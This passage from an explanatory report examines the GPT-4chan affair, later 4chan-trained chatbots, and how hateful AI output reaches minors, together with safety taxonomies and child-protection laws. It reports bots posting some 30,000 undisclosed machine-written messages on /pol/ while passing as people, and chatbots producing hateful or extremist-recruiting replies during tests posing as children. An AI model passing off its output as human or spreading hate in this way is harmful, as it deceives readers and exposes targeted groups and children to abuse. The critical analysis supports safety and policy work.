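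Hugging Face changed its position more than once over the next few days. At first it left the model up and only switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, explained why in a discussion that a critic had opened on the site (KCramer, in *Decision to Post*). He wrote that Kilcher had clearly warned people about the model, and that researchers could use it to see what such training does and to study a forum whose posts already turn up in pretraining data. But he called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". Hugging Face then hurried to restrict access to the model, and soon afterwards disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere.

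### No documented harm

Kilcher's main defence was that nobody had shown any harm. He told Vice he had heard of "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, had criticised him on Twitter and Hugging Face, and he repeatedly asked her for an example of harm.

Kilcher's critics didn't produce a case of harm, and several replied that this was the wrong thing to ask for. The researcher Anna Rogers compared the effect on readers' mental health to passive smoking, which does cumulative damage. Another Twitter user compared Kilcher to a polluter who demands to see the lung cancer his fumes have caused.

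Some arithmetic shows why the lack of a known case says so little. Suppose each of the 30,000 posts had one chance in 100,000 of contributing to something serious, such as a reader's decision to threaten someone. The number is invented. The chance that at least one post did so is then

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{30000}\approx 0.26.$$

Nobody would probably trace that threat back to one anonymous post among the thousands the reader had seen. If the posts instead hardened many readers' views very slightly, there would be no incident to trace.

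Epidemiologists showed that smoke causes cancer by comparing people who had breathed it with people who hadn't. Nobody compared /pol/ users who read the bots' posts with users who didn't, and doing so on an anonymous board would be very hard. The cumulative argument therefore explains how the bots could have caused harm without a known victim, but it doesn't show that they did.

Os Keyes, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, replied differently, telling Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that Kilcher therefore should not have waited for proof of it. Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient, similarly imagined someone who publishes a kit for spreading malware and says a few days later that it must be harmless because no victim has come forward. This argument is stronger against the release than against the posts. The posts stopped after two days, while the files are still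 in circulation and can be misused at any time. Kilcher was right that nobody had documented harm, but since nobody had looked for it, he was wrong to treat this as a sign that there was none.

### A forum that was already hateful

Kilcher also argued that his bots could hardly make /pol/ worse. He told The Verge that both bots and "very bad language" were "completely expected" there, and told Vice that his bots were among the mildest things on the site. Someone could have checked the claim about mildness against the logs he had kept of the bots' exchanges, but he cited no such comparison.

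The argument is somewhat persuasive if the question is how much hateful text people read. If the bots wrote 10% of all posts, they added about 11% to what humans had written. A user who reads a fixed number of posts a day would not have read more because of the bots, but about one post in ten would have come from a machine instead of a person with similar things to say.

The bots could also have made opinions seem more widely held than they were, because ten programs looked like a crowd. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, wrote that the bots had "self-evidently" contributed to the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Nobody had measured either effect, so this overstates what was known. Kurenkov made the more careful claim that the effect may have been small, but that a small effect isn't necessarily negligible.

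The objection about consent applies whether the effect was large or small. Oakden-Rayner argued that Kilcher had experimented on people without telling or asking them, and that no ethics board would have allowed it. She said that /pol/'s readers included minors and members of the groups the posts attacked. She gave no figures, but both claims are plausible for a large public forum. Users of /pol/ may well expect abuse and bots, as Kilcher said, but that doesn't mean they agreed to take part in an experiment.

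Kilcher answered that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was a prank. University rules may not have bound him, but the project looked a good deal like research. Kurenkov found messages on Kilcher's public Discord server showing that Kilcher had first planned to write a paper about the bots, as a sort of Turing test of whether people would take them for human. He dropped that plan but kept the logs and offered them to researchers. The reasons for asking people's consent apply whether the results appear in a journal or a video.

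The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, suggests that Kilcher could have justified posting a limited number of outputs on 4chan as part of a rigorous study. He did not conduct such a study. According to Kurenkov, the written messages on Kilcher's Discord server contain no discussion of ethics or possible harm.

### What other models could already do

Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner to name a harm that a person could have caused with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words", all of which were also free to download.

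The comparison with a list of swear words fails on Kilcher's own evidence. Unlike a list, the model could hold a conversation, and people spent days debating whether it was a government agent. In his video, Kilcher praised it for responding to context and for talking coherently about events that happened long after its training data ended. Vee argues that the social risk of such language arises when a person interprets it. A reader interprets a fluent reply differently from a string of obscenities.

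GPT-J is a better comparison, since Kilcher had built his model from it and anyone else could do the same with the same public dataset. His release reduced the effort required. According to Kurenkov, Kilcher gave anyone who wanted a hate speech bot an outline of how to make the model, the finished model, and the code for running it. That person would still have had to write the bot. Kilcher said this was the hard part, and that 4chan and most other sites would block it, as 4chan had eventually blocked him. That is a real obstacle, but a programmer who knows nothing about training models might find it easier to write the bot than to make the model.

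GPT-4chan also produced toxic text from harmless prompts more readily than a general model. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who had opened the discussion on Hugging Face, tried it four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One attempt produced a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. She judged three of the four results toxic and reasoned that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts on 4chan were too. Four trials are too few to support that estimate, because three out of four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The bots were also replying to 4chan threads, not to the tweets she used.

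Kilcher and his critics also disagreed about what someone could do with the model. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Vice to imagine what a hundred coordinated people could do, given that one person had produced 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher replied that it was hard to get the model to say anything targeted. If so, the model would be a poor tool for harassing a particular person but could still flood a forum. Kurenkov was sure that the 1,400 downloads had not come from academics, but he offered no evidence of who had downloaded the model. None of Kilcher's critics named a hate campaign that had used it.

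Kilcher was largely right that GPT-4chan added no new capability. He was less convincing in treating the effort it saved as insignificant, especially since he also recommended the model to researchers. If GPT-J would have served trolls just as well, the same was true for researchers, and there was little reason to publish GPT-4chan.

### Research use and gated access

Researchers can use a model that writes like /pol/ to generate examples for training hate speech detectors, and GPT-4chan's TruthfulQA score drew attention to weaknesses in that test. Kilcher said he had published the model so that others could reproduce his results.

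None of this required Kilcher to give the model to everybody. Oakden-Rayner proposed copying medicine, where researchers who want sensitive patient data register, describe their project and sign an agreement. MIMIC, one collection of such data, also requires applicants to take a course in research ethics. Kilcher already made researchers ask him for his logs, and he could have done the same with the model without any help from Hugging Face.

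After Hugging Face blocked the model, Kilcher asked what he could do to bring it back. Writing as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, he accepted registration, warnings or any other condition, though he worried that a ban on all experiments with people would rule out good uses as well as bad. The company eventually decided to block the model indefinitely because its staff couldn't find a licence or access gate that would ensure people used it only for research.

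Requiring access controls to prevent all misuse is a demanding standard, and the controls on medical data wouldn't meet it either, since a researcher who signs an agreement can still break it. Access controls make misuse rarer and let the host record who received each copy, but they have to be in place from the first day. By the time Hugging Face had built them, copies were available elsewhere, so people could easily avoid both the controls and the later block. The block still made access harder for some people, and Kilcher reported that many researchers were asking him for the model.

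ToxiGen's researchers faced the same choice. Their dataset is a fair comparison because they also produced hateful text by machine, and far more of it than Kilcher's bots did. But they posted none of it to an unsuspecting forum, and a person who fills in the form to download ToxiGen gets a fixed set of sentences, not a model that can reply to people.

ToxiGen justified taking the risk by arguing that its methods "provide far greater value in helping to combat such language", and its results with classifiers supported that claim. Kilcher's documentation made no such case for releasing his model. Kurenkov concedes that ToxiGen and similar papers also teach readers how to generate hate speech. Those papers were written for other researchers, though, while Kilcher addressed a large YouTube audience.

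### The condemnation and the abuse

On 21 June 2022, two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political theorist Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two of the researchers who had compiled the /pol/ dataset, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou. Kurenkov also signed.

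Liang and Reich's statement was narrower than its reputation suggests. They accepted that there could be reasonable grounds for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They objected to Kilcher's decision to deceptively post more than 30,000 hateful messages, without disclosing that a bot wrote them, on a board they linked to white supremacist violence. They opened by regretting that the field had no rules for releasing such models, but they did not propose any.

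Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed both the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan and the statement condemning it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that a condemnation of one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that more civil and actionable approaches must exist. His objection to the form of the protest had merit. By the time the statement appeared, the bots had stopped, Hugging Face had blocked the model, and Kilcher had told The Verge that if he criticised himself for anything, it would mostly be for starting the project at all. Hundreds of signatures against one man could do little more about GPT-4chan itself. Oakden-Rayner's proposal that hosts should review models for possible harm and restrict access to dangerous ones gave them something specific to do. But a field without written rules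 has few ways to establish a norm other than saying publicly that someone has broken it.

After Oakden-Rayner's exchange with Kilcher, people sent her transphobic and otherwise hateful messages, which she described as a consequence of speaking out against unethical behaviour in AI. Kilcher condemned the messages. They are the clearest harm to a named person in the affair, and they came from the publicity around the project. Because people wrote them, they aren't evidence of how GPT-4chan's output affects its readers. Kurenkov had noticed that some of Kilcher's followers were already extremely hostile to AI ethics researchers, and that Kilcher had tweeted that these researchers were "just mad" because he had tricked them.

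### Newer models trained on 4chan

Several developers, most of them using pseudonyms, have since published models trained on 4chan. The name "4chan" can be misleading because /pol/ is only one of the site's many boards.

The closest successor to Kilcher's model is frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained on more than two million threads from the same /pol/ dataset. Exulan's *Packed /pol/ threads and greentext* offers newer /pol/ posts, from 2014 to 2025, prepared for training and unfiltered for slurs or ideology, along with a small add-on that adapts another Qwen model to them. v2ray states in *GPT4chan Series Release* that the training data for two models with almost the same name as Kilcher's exclude /pol/ and come mostly from other boards in 2023. v2ray's reasons for training on 4chan were that its replies are coherent and that an imitation of it is fun to talk to.

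The best-known recent claim concerns Assistant_Pepe, a series of three chatbots that the developer SicariusSicariiStuff released in 2026 and intended to be both helpful and rude. The developer has also published a 4chan dataset, which *Underwater Basket Weaving Tapestries* describes as 1,000 conversations from "various boards" between 2018 and 2024, without a breakdown by board. Even if all three chatbots were trained on that dataset, they would provide little evidence about /pol/ in particular.

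| Model | 4chan data | Access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4chan | /pol/, 2016–2019 | Blocked on Hugging Face since 2022 |
| Yotsuba | /pol/, 2016–2019 | Maker approves each request |
| Exulan's add-on | /pol/, 2014–2025 | Available on Hugging Face |
| GPT4chan 8B and 24B | Other boards, mostly 2023 | Available on Hugging Face |
| Assistant_Pepe 8B, 32B and 70B | 4chan, boards not specified | Available on Hugging Face |

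### Did 4chan data make Assistant_Pepe cleverer?

The developer claims that 4chan data improved the models' general ability. The evidence is in the documentation of the largest one, SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026). The model scored 35.25 for intelligence on UGI, a public leaderboard for uncensored models, compared with 30.87 and 31.37 for two of Meta's own Llama models of the same size. It also answered two trick questions that the developer says neither its base model nor other companies' models could reliably get right. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away.

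The leaderboard result is some evidence of a gain, because someone other than the developer ran the test. But it can't show that the 4chan data caused the gain. The developer trained the model for less positivity and almost no refusals as well as for the forum's style, and published no version trained the same way without the 4chan posts. The trick questions are weaker evidence. There are only two, and the developer made several versions of the model and chose the one that showed this "lateral thinking". With enough versions, one may answer both questions correctly by luck.

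The developer's own results also count against the claim. The 32-billion-parameter model learned from the same data as the largest one but never answers both trick questions correctly. In SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (2026), the developer concedes that this model is "obviously not as smart" as the largest and may be worse than the smallest at tasks such as coding. The two accounts disagree on whether its base was Qwen 2.5 or Qwen 3. Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026) describes the smallest model's base as "abliterated", meaning that someone had already altered it to remove refusals, which can raise a model's scores on some tests without adding to its knowledge.

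Yotsuba, which offers a more direct comparison for /pol/ data, scored lower than the Qwen model it was built from on ten of 11 tests of general ability, mathematics and science. Its score on one mathematics test fell from 36.3 to 27.8. Its TruthfulQA score also fell, from 56.3 to 48.5, whereas Kilcher had found an improvement with GPT-4chan. Yotsuba's developers blame conspiracy theories and satire in the posts. This comparison also lacks a control, so Qwen might have lost as much from further training on any large set of casual conversations. Still, nothing published about these models gives developers a good reason to use /pol/ to make a chatbot more capable.

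### What hosts allow now

Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan but still hosts similar models and data, under conditions that vary by uploader. frzr-labs gives Yotsuba's files only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy it can verify. Exulan's /pol/ data are open to anyone who shares contact details and accepts the terms. v2ray only asks users to limit its models to research and to moderate the models' replies before posting them.

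Yotsuba's licence also addresses what went wrong in 2022 by forbidding users to post the output in public or send it to anyone who has not agreed to receive it after reading a warning. Hugging Face's notice on the GPT-4chan page is narrower. It defines misuse as intentionally generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots, so it does not cover websites that permit them. Kilcher had rightly objected to this dependence on other sites' rules.

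A licence can't stop someone who has the files and ignores it, so the check before download matters more. Yotsuba's page showed six downloads in a month, against more than 1,400 in a few days for GPT-4chan, though much of that difference must come from Kilcher's publicity. The check also covers only the files. frzr-labs invites visitors to try Yotsuba on a separate website, and Featherless, which runs open-weight models for paying customers, offers the smallest Assistant_Pepe and advertises its "very low to extremely low censorship". Featherless customers can run the model without downloading anything or writing code.

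## How hateful output reaches people, and what is known about minors

Hateful text from a language model can reach readers through unlabelled forum posts, a chatbot's public replies on a social network, characters that people build to be hateful, companion and role-play apps, and copies that users repost and ranking systems promote. Some readers look for this text, and others come across it by chance. The difference matters for minors because an age check can stop a child from using a chatbot, but not from seeing the same text in a social media feed.

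### Forums and public replies

GPT-4chan's bots wrote unlabelled posts in 4chan threads, and anyone who opened those threads could read them without seeking them out. 4chan doesn't require an account, so it has no record of its readers' dates of birth, and nobody has counted the minors among them.

A chatbot's public reply carries the chatbot's name, so readers know where it came from. The reply can be seen by many people besides the person who tagged the chatbot. Grok's French post about Auschwitz had more than a million views, and Gab AI's account on X drew roughly 160 impressions per reply.

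The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that monitors antisemitism, ranked Grok last of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The ranking is based on Grok's responses to testers and doesn't measure what X users saw. But it matters more for Grok than it would for a private chatbot, because any X user can prompt such a response in a public thread.

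The only age check on this route is the social network's own. Meta, Google, TikTok, Roblox and others are adding protections that depend on working out which accounts belong to children, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Even if a network knows that a user is 14, it can hide a hateful reply from that user only if a person or a classifier has flagged it, and classifiers miss many hateful replies that are politely worded.

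### Hateful characters and companion apps

On character platforms, users create a character by writing a description of it, and can publish the character for others to talk to. Some are designed to be hateful. In late 2025 the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremists, described custom chatbots that spoke in Hitler's style and promoted his genocidal ideology, according to The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025).

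For *Character Flaws*, the network analysis company Graphika looked for the people who make such characters. Its analysts collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums about character chatbots, and read 4chan archives and Discord servers. They found tens of thousands of potentially dangerous characters, according to press coverage that Graphika quotes. That total combines sexualised minor characters, advocates of eating disorders or self-harm, and hateful or violent extremists. CyberScoop gives Hitler and people associated with school shootings as examples of the last group. The method is good for learning how the makers work, but it doesn't show how many people talk to the extremist characters or how old those people are.

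Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, tried an extremist chatbot on Character.AI, a popular platform for chatbot characters. According to GNET, its creator had described it as a senior commander of the Islamic State. It glorified the group and tried to recruit Hall. He then made a temporary Osama bin Laden chatbot, which expressed extremist views just as openly. Hall did not claim that chatbots were already recruiting terrorists. Praise for a terrorist group isn't always hate speech, though it often comes with contempt for people of other religions.

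Most people who talk to an extremist character have chosen to, but a character's name in search results doesn't always show its purpose. A pupil who wants to question a historical figure for homework could pick a Hitler character written to convert users to Nazism.

People open companion apps for friendship, romance or entertainment, so a hateful remark there is more likely to be unwelcome. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited the five most popular companion apps that met its criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers recorded stereotypes, erotica and manipulative design, but they sent the characters only a few messages, so the audit can't show how often a companion says something hateful. It does show that an app can present content its users didn't ask for. In Linky, unknown characters or people sent uninvited messages,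 and the opening screen included characters whose descriptions suggested incest. That content was sexual, but an app could deliver hateful content in the same way.

Age checks on these apps have often been weak. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says in an undated guide that Character.AI asked users for their date of birth, which they could easily falsify.

### Reposts and ranking

Users can copy or screenshot a chatbot's reply and post it anywhere. The original service's filters, warnings and age checks don't apply to the copy, which often also lacks the label identifying it as machine-written.

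Ranking systems then decide how many people see the copy. A common design estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, and adds up the estimates:

$$\text{score}=\sum_a w_a\,p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the user takes action $a$, such as liking or replying, and $w_a$ is the weight the network gives that action. The posts with the highest scores appear first.

Suppose a social network ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photo has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.09. A hateful post has a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.31. These numbers are invented, but they show how a ranking system can promote hate without anyone intending it. The formula counts an angry reply from a member of the targeted group the same as an approving one.

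The experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite suggests that toxic posts can also keep people on a site, so a system that ranks posts by expected engagement may promote them.

It is hard to judge how much AI-generated hate reaches people through social media. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examines 307 AI-generated items posted to Meta's platforms, TikTok, X and YouTube between January 2025 and February 2026. CyberWell, which tracks antisemitism online, checked that each item was antisemitic. The collection confirms that such posts reach the largest networks, but 307 is the number CyberWell gathered, not an estimate of the total.

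Neo-Nazi networks used voice cloning to produce English versions of Hitler's speeches, and by September 2024 the videos had more than 50 million views, according to research that GNET cites. The words came from Hitler, not a language model, so the figure shows how far hateful material can spread on social networks, but not how much of it chatbots write. It also combines views from the networks' ranking algorithms with views from followers and shared links. Only the social networks' records could separate these sources or show how many of the viewers were children.

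### How many minors use chatbots

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, 64% had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Nearly 30% of parents didn't know whether their child used one.

The best-known figure for companions is higher. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. Rauh and colleagues report that about a third did so for social reasons such as friendship, romance or practising conversation.

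These two surveys conflict if companions are a kind of chatbot, because the share of teenagers who have used companions can't exceed the share who have used any chatbot. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, at about three percentage points either way for each survey if the samples were random. Wording is a more likely cause, since a teenager might count a game character or a voice assistant as a companion but not as a chatbot. The companion survey therefore doesn't show that 72% of teenagers have used an app like Character.AI.

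According to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general put the number of American Character.AI accounts with a declared age under 18 at 2.1 million. This count, which comes from company records, misses teenagers who claimed to be adults and may count a teenager with two accounts twice.

None of these figures measures exposure to hate. No published survey appears to ask minors how often a chatbot has written something hateful to them. Surveys about hate from any source can't show how much of it was machine-written, because they rely on what respondents noticed, and readers often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a post.

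### Tests with child accounts

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, ran the largest test of Character.AI with child accounts (ParentsTogether Action, 2025). Adult researchers posed as children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and some began within minutes of the start.

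According to The Georgia Virtue's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*, the researchers sorted these interactions into five categories: grooming and sexual exploitation; emotional manipulation and addiction; violence and harm to oneself or others; mental health risks; and racism and hate speech. The total of 669 covers all five, so it is not a count of hateful replies.

Hate speech can be hard to distinguish from bullying. In one of the best-known examples, a character based on Eeyore, from Winnie-the-Pooh, told a supposed 13-year-old autistic girl that people had come to her birthday party only to mock her. This is hate speech if the character presented her autism as the reason for the mockery, but bullying if it would have told any child the same thing. The distinction affects the statistics, though it may mean little to the child.

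The test showed that Character.AI exposed child accounts to serious harm at the time. It is less useful for estimating what ordinary teenagers saw, because researchers looking for danger choose different characters and ask different questions. To find out whether the platform treated children worse than adults, someone would need to repeat the conversations from adult accounts.

Other tests in which users posed as teenagers looked at different dangers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up three ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds in 2025 and tested them for two hours, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme. IBTimes UK describes another investigation, in which eight of ten chatbots helped users posing as teenagers plan attacks. That result isn't a rate of hateful output, because an answer can help someone attack a school without demeaning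 anyone for a protected characteristic.

### Why studies of young people say little about hate

Most research on young people and AI companions focuses on sex, self-harm and emotional dependence. There are good reasons for this, including lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, but it means that hate gets less attention.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of companions, 1,489 from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. Sexual content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers' posts. Teenagers mentioned attachment and dependence most often, in 19% of their posts. The researchers had no separate code for hate. They started from an existing list of risks and added codes for themes it had missed, stopping after 219 posts, when they no longer found new ones. Hate was evidently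 not a common theme in those posts. This is only weak evidence that teenagers rarely encounter it in companions, since people may not write about a racist remark that they found ordinary or funny.

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice what leaves a visible trace, such as hours of use at night or a sexual message in a chat log. A slur in a log would also stand out, but a character that repeats politely worded stereotypes about immigrants probably wouldn't, because each message would look like ordinary conversation.

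Real conversations would be better evidence than forum posts, and a few researchers have obtained some. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 logs of their Character.AI chats. The researchers showed eight excerpts to parents and to experts in developmental psychology. Parents tended to call a conversation risky as soon as something alarming appeared, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, while experts looked for patterns over time. The experts' approach seems better suited to implicit hate, because remarks that may look trivial individually may teach contempt when repeated. The excerpts were chosen for variety, so the study gives no rate for any kind of content.

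Safeguards have also had little testing. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that most of the protections described were only proposals. Few researchers had built any, and fewer had evaluated them. One study they cite tested moderation systems on young people's conversations with AI, and even the best system missed about one in three risky exchanges. That figure covers every kind of risk, so the miss rate for hate could be higher or lower.

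### What safety categories leave out

The tools developers use to define and measure safety have a related gap. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 sets of safety categories, from companies' moderation tools to benchmarks about children. They checked whether each category's definition describes the model's output, the user's intent, or the user's situation. Of the 174 categories, 144 had definitions clear enough to classify.

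| What the definition describes | Categories | Share of the 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output | 104 | 72% |
| The user's intent | 25 | 17% |
| The user's state, or the effect on the user | 15 | 10% |

Fourteen of the 15 categories in the last row come from frameworks that deal specifically with children. The other is OpenAI's category for self-harm. In ten of the 15, the AI system is the source of the harm, for instance by encouraging dependence. None of the 144 categories covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Many of the frameworks mention child abuse, but as something a model must not describe or encourage, or a user must not seek.

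MinorBench, a test of content risks for children, also evaluates what the model writes in all six of its categories, including the one for hateful content. A good score shows that a chatbot avoids hateful replies to a child's questions, but not that it responds well to a child who has encountered hate elsewhere.

Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages based on research into how children disclose abuse. In one, a child asking for homework help mentions violence at home in passing. They sent each message to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the 30 responses included the open, non-leading question that specialists recommend. All six chatbots recognised the danger when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, but did much worse when children mentioned their own situation indirectly.

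These results don't prove that the missing category caused the poor responses. The sample was only 30 replies, and a developer could train a chatbot to handle such messages without a named category for them. The two researchers also disagreed about six of the replies before they settled the scores. The audit of the definitions is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it against the published texts.

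The finding is about abuse, but it applies to hate in at least two ways. A hateful sentence gets the same label whether the reader is an adult moderator or a 12-year-old from the group it attacks, because the definition describes only the sentence. Also, when a girl writes that boys at school call her a racist name, she is disclosing harm by other people, which none of the categories covers. A filter that detects only the slur might block her message. Egal and Taskin warn about this kind of mistake in general, because the classifiers they examined produce flags meant to block, filter or refuse.

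Adding a category wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Children often complain about their families without being in danger, so a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. Automatically alerting the parents could make matters worse if one of them is the abuser. Any detector would also have to inspect children's private conversations. Egal and Taskin propose that companies first measure and report how their systems respond, which avoids most of these difficulties.

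### Is most hateful output solicited?

Someone might object that this treats users as victims when most of them asked for the output they received. An anonymous expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) said, "Most toxic content comes from users prodding the AI", and added that users are not innocent people whom a chatbot suddenly floods with hate speech and pornography.

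The survey's 272 participants rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and could read one another's comments. The objection was one expert's reply to other participants, not the panel's conclusion. Across the risks, the panel rated users as at most moderately responsible and assigned the most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The risk under discussion covered violence, pornography, profanity and illegal material as well as hate speech, so the expert may have been thinking of requests for erotica as much as requests for racism.

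The objection is probably right about how hateful text comes to be written. Leading chatbots seldom write it unless someone tries to make them, although GPT-4chan and Grok sometimes did so unprompted.

It is much weaker as a claim about who reads the text. People who pick an extremist character have usually asked for what they get, and so have many users of role-play apps. Nobody on /pol/ asked for the posts by GPT-4chan's bots, and nobody who scrolls past a repost has asked for it. With a public reply, one person asks and everyone else simply sees it. If $v$ different people view the reply, including the person who asked, the share who didn't ask is

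$$1-\frac{1}{v}.$$

At 160 views, that is more than 99%.

A few public replies can reach more people than many private ones. Suppose chatbots write 1,000 hateful replies, all at users' request. If 990 stay in private chats and 10 appear in public, each seen by 160 people including the requester, there are 2,590 readings. The people who asked account for only 1,000 of these, so 61% of the readings are unsolicited. The real proportions are unknown, but the example shows that the expert's claim could be true even if most exposure is unwanted.

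Another participant in the survey compared AI to a knife, whose maker isn't responsible for stabbings. The comment was about discrimination, but it supports the same view of users. The comparison works fairly well when someone tricks a general model in private, but badly when a company publishes its chatbot's replies to millions of people, because the company also controls who sees them. It is also less convincing when the user is a child, since shops aren't allowed to sell knives to children.

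### Rules that protect minors

Laws that protect children online mostly target pornography, self-harm and contact with strangers. Their effect on hateful chatbot output depends on where the text appears.

| Place | Main rules | What they do about hate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Major social networks must keep under-16s from holding accounts; industry codes cover AI companions | The account rule reduces exposure in feeds; the codes focus on sexual, self-harm and similar content |
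| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Lists abuse based on race, religion, sex and other characteristics, and incitement to hatred, as harmful to children |
| European Union | Digital Services Act and AI Act | General duties to protect minors on platforms; a ban on AI that exploits age-related vulnerability and causes significant harm |
| California | SB 243, on companion chatbots | Safeguards concern suicide, sexual material and reminders that the user is talking to a machine |

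Of these rules, only the British Act names hate as a danger to children. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from hate, but don't have to use the strict age checks required for pornography. The Act doesn't cover every chatbot, as Ofcom found in Grok's case. It seems to cover Character.AI, because users there share characters and can talk to one another in group chats.

Since December 2025, Australia has required people to be at least 16 to have a social media account. The rule applies to feeds, where ranking matters most, but doesn't cover a teenager's private conversations with a chatbot. A 16-year-old can still have an account, and some sites show posts to people without one.

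In the EU, the duty to protect minors applies more clearly to a hateful reply that Grok posts on X than to the same reply in a private chat. Egal and Taskin add that neither European law specifies how a chatbot should respond to a child who discloses harm.

California enacted SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and AI CERTs calls it the first law aimed specifically at chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 US state bills on chatbot safety. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

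For hateful output, the argument against relying on age checks is fairly strong, because a check at one chatbot doesn't keep minors from seeing hateful text from forum bots or in public replies and reposts. The demand for documented harm is less helpful, because few researchers have measured minors' exposure to hateful output. A lawmaker who waited for documentation might wait a long time, whatever the size of the problem.

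### Character.AI and ChatGPT for Teens

Character.AI no longer allows minors to have the open-ended chats that the campaign groups tested. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end these chats for users under 18 and introduce a new system for estimating ages (Fortune, 2025). The restriction took effect on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Teenagers kept access to other features, such as interactive stories.

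Character.AI announced on 12 October that it had sought bankruptcy protection to sell itself under court supervision, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer offered more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims for $20 million.

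The terms of the sale exclude the accounts of users under 18 and the data attached to them. If the platform has recorded a teenager as an adult, that teenager's account and data would presumably still go to the buyer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

OpenAI has kept teenagers on its service and given them a separate version, which launched on 18 August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The version has extra protections on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic content. OpenAI has also begun to publish tests of how its models perform for users under 18. Hate is not among the topics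 it lists for either the protections or the tests.

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards against hate apply to teenagers as well as adults, so the lack of a separate rule for teenagers doesn't mean that ChatGPT will write racist material for a 14-year-old. But those safeguards don't take account of a younger reader, and parents can't use OpenAI's list of published tests to compare how the teenage and adult versions handle hate.

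Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media warned that the software can mistake a teenager for an adult, and that teenagers who lied about their age may stay in the adult version, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). Such errors probably matter less for hate than for sexual content, because the adult version has rules against hate too.

Parents can link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts in some dangerous situations. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test in which two of four linked parents' accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. OpenAI's announcement mentions no alert for hateful content, so a parent would have to learn about such content from the child or the chat itself.

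## What hateful output does to the groups it targets

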